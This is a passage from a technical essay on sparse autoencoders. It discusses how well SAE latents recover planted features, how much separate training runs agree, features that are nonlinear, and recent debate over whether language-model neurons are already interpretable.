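A latent can fail in this way because its direction and its activation come from different parts of the SAE. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a latent with direction 0.92f₁ + 0.39f₂, which activates only if the input's projection onto that direction exceeds 1. Feature 1 alone gives a projection of 0.92, and both features together give 1.31. The latent's direction matches feature 1, but it activates only when both features are present.

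Most synthetic benchmarks can't test causal role, because their vectors don't feed into a network. Even with a perfect decoder MCC and F1, determining whether a network uses the latent's direction would still require an intervention.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers often train the same SAE several times on a language model without labels and check whether the runs agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed. They matched latents one-to-one between runs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

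Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents, and it increased with longer training. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

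Many of these unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Song and colleagues consider higher agreement achievable and propose measuring it routinely. Their score is decoder MCC with a second SAE's directions in place of the planted ones. They checked it on synthetic data, where they could calculate both versions for TopK SAEs:

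| Latents and planted features | MCC with planted directions | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 latents, 16 features | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 160 latents, 80 features | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 latents, 800 features | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first test has only eight dimensions, so chance alone would give a score of roughly 0.6. A standard SAE scored 0.63, so it recovered almost nothing.

In the second test, the runs disagreed although each had found nearly all the features. The score against the planted directions averages only the 80 best-matched latents, while the score between runs also includes the 80 spare ones. If the best-matched latents agreed perfectly, an average of 0.54 among the spare ones would produce a score of 0.77 between runs. Low agreement can therefore come from spare latents instead of poor recovery.

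Agreement was never higher than recovery in these tests, and Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound on recovery. That is reasonable if the errors are independent across runs. Two latents that each have a cosine of c with the same feature, and otherwise point in unrelated directions, have a cosine of only c² with each other, or 0.56 for c = 0.75.

The bound fails when every run makes the same error. In one of the earlier examples of hedging, the single latent's lowest-error direction had a cosine of only 0.76 with the planted feature. Every run that trains successfully will find that direction, so agreement between runs is 1. Absorption can produce the same result.

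The three tests could not reveal this problem because their active features were drawn at random, without correlations or hierarchy. Marks and colleagues had already found a few latents that appeared in two runs but matched no planted feature.

Runs can also agree because they started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, was initialized with the same seed. They suspect that this explains the good agreement another team found between SAEs on neighbouring layers. If two SAEs start with the same latent directions, and each trained latent has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, matched latents will have a cosine similarity of about 0.64 even if training changed them in unrelated ways.

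On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.80 with a TopK SAE of 16,384 latents, far above the roughly 0.14 expected by chance. They chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so this is close to a best case. The result is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because 0.80 is an average similarity and 42% is the share of latents above a similarity threshold. If 42% of latents matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.4, the average would be 0.63. The SAEs also differed in width and came from different parts of the model.

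Frequent latents were more consistent than rare ones, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues also asked a language model to compare the descriptions of matched latents on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. This is good evidence that latents with similar directions in different runs represent similar concepts, but it doesn't show that those concepts are the units the network uses.

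### Features that are not single directions

Runs may also disagree because the network has no unique set of directions to find. Paulo and Belrose cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear, and propose that different seeds may approximate these features with different directions.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane. Four latents spaced 90° apart can reconstruct every point, with at most two active at once. The same four latents rotated by 45° work equally well. Two runs could therefore both reconstruct the circle perfectly while their matched latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

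In this case the plane is the right answer. A score for subspaces, like the block version of the Amari index, would give both runs full credit, but scores for single directions would not. Neither SynthSAEBench nor *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* plants any circles. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can represent features nonlinearly but expect this to be inefficient. How common such features are in language models matters a great deal for these benchmarks, but it can't be determined from the toy network.

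### Are real networks as entangled as the benchmarks?

Another doubt concerns superposition itself. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons, the hidden units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly a misreading. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find one of the original examples of superposition in an image model.

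Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He thinks much of the remaining confusion comes from neurons starting to detect related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

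In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

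*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in each case. This neuron would count as a merger in a benchmark that defined features by their inputs, but as a clean feature if they were defined by their outputs.

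Others question how far the results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, considers the Goodfire work well thought through but notes that nobody can say whether it applies to labs' models whose architectures are not public.

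Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, superposition would remain in the vectors most SAEs take as input. Each neuron adds its own direction to its layer's output. A transformer layer commonly has about four times as many neurons as its output has dimensions, so these directions must overlap, as they do in the benchmarks.

The sparsity would be very different, though. In SynthSAEBench, about 0.2% of the features are active on an average input, while the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons. With four neurons per dimension, that is about 0.86 active neurons for every dimension. By the rough formula k ln(N/k), where k of N neurons are active, recovering their activations would take about 1.3 times as many dimensions as the layer has. An SAE trained on the layer's output therefore probably couldn't recover them, even if the neurons were the true features. A researcher who believes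 the neurons are the true features can read their activations directly from the network.
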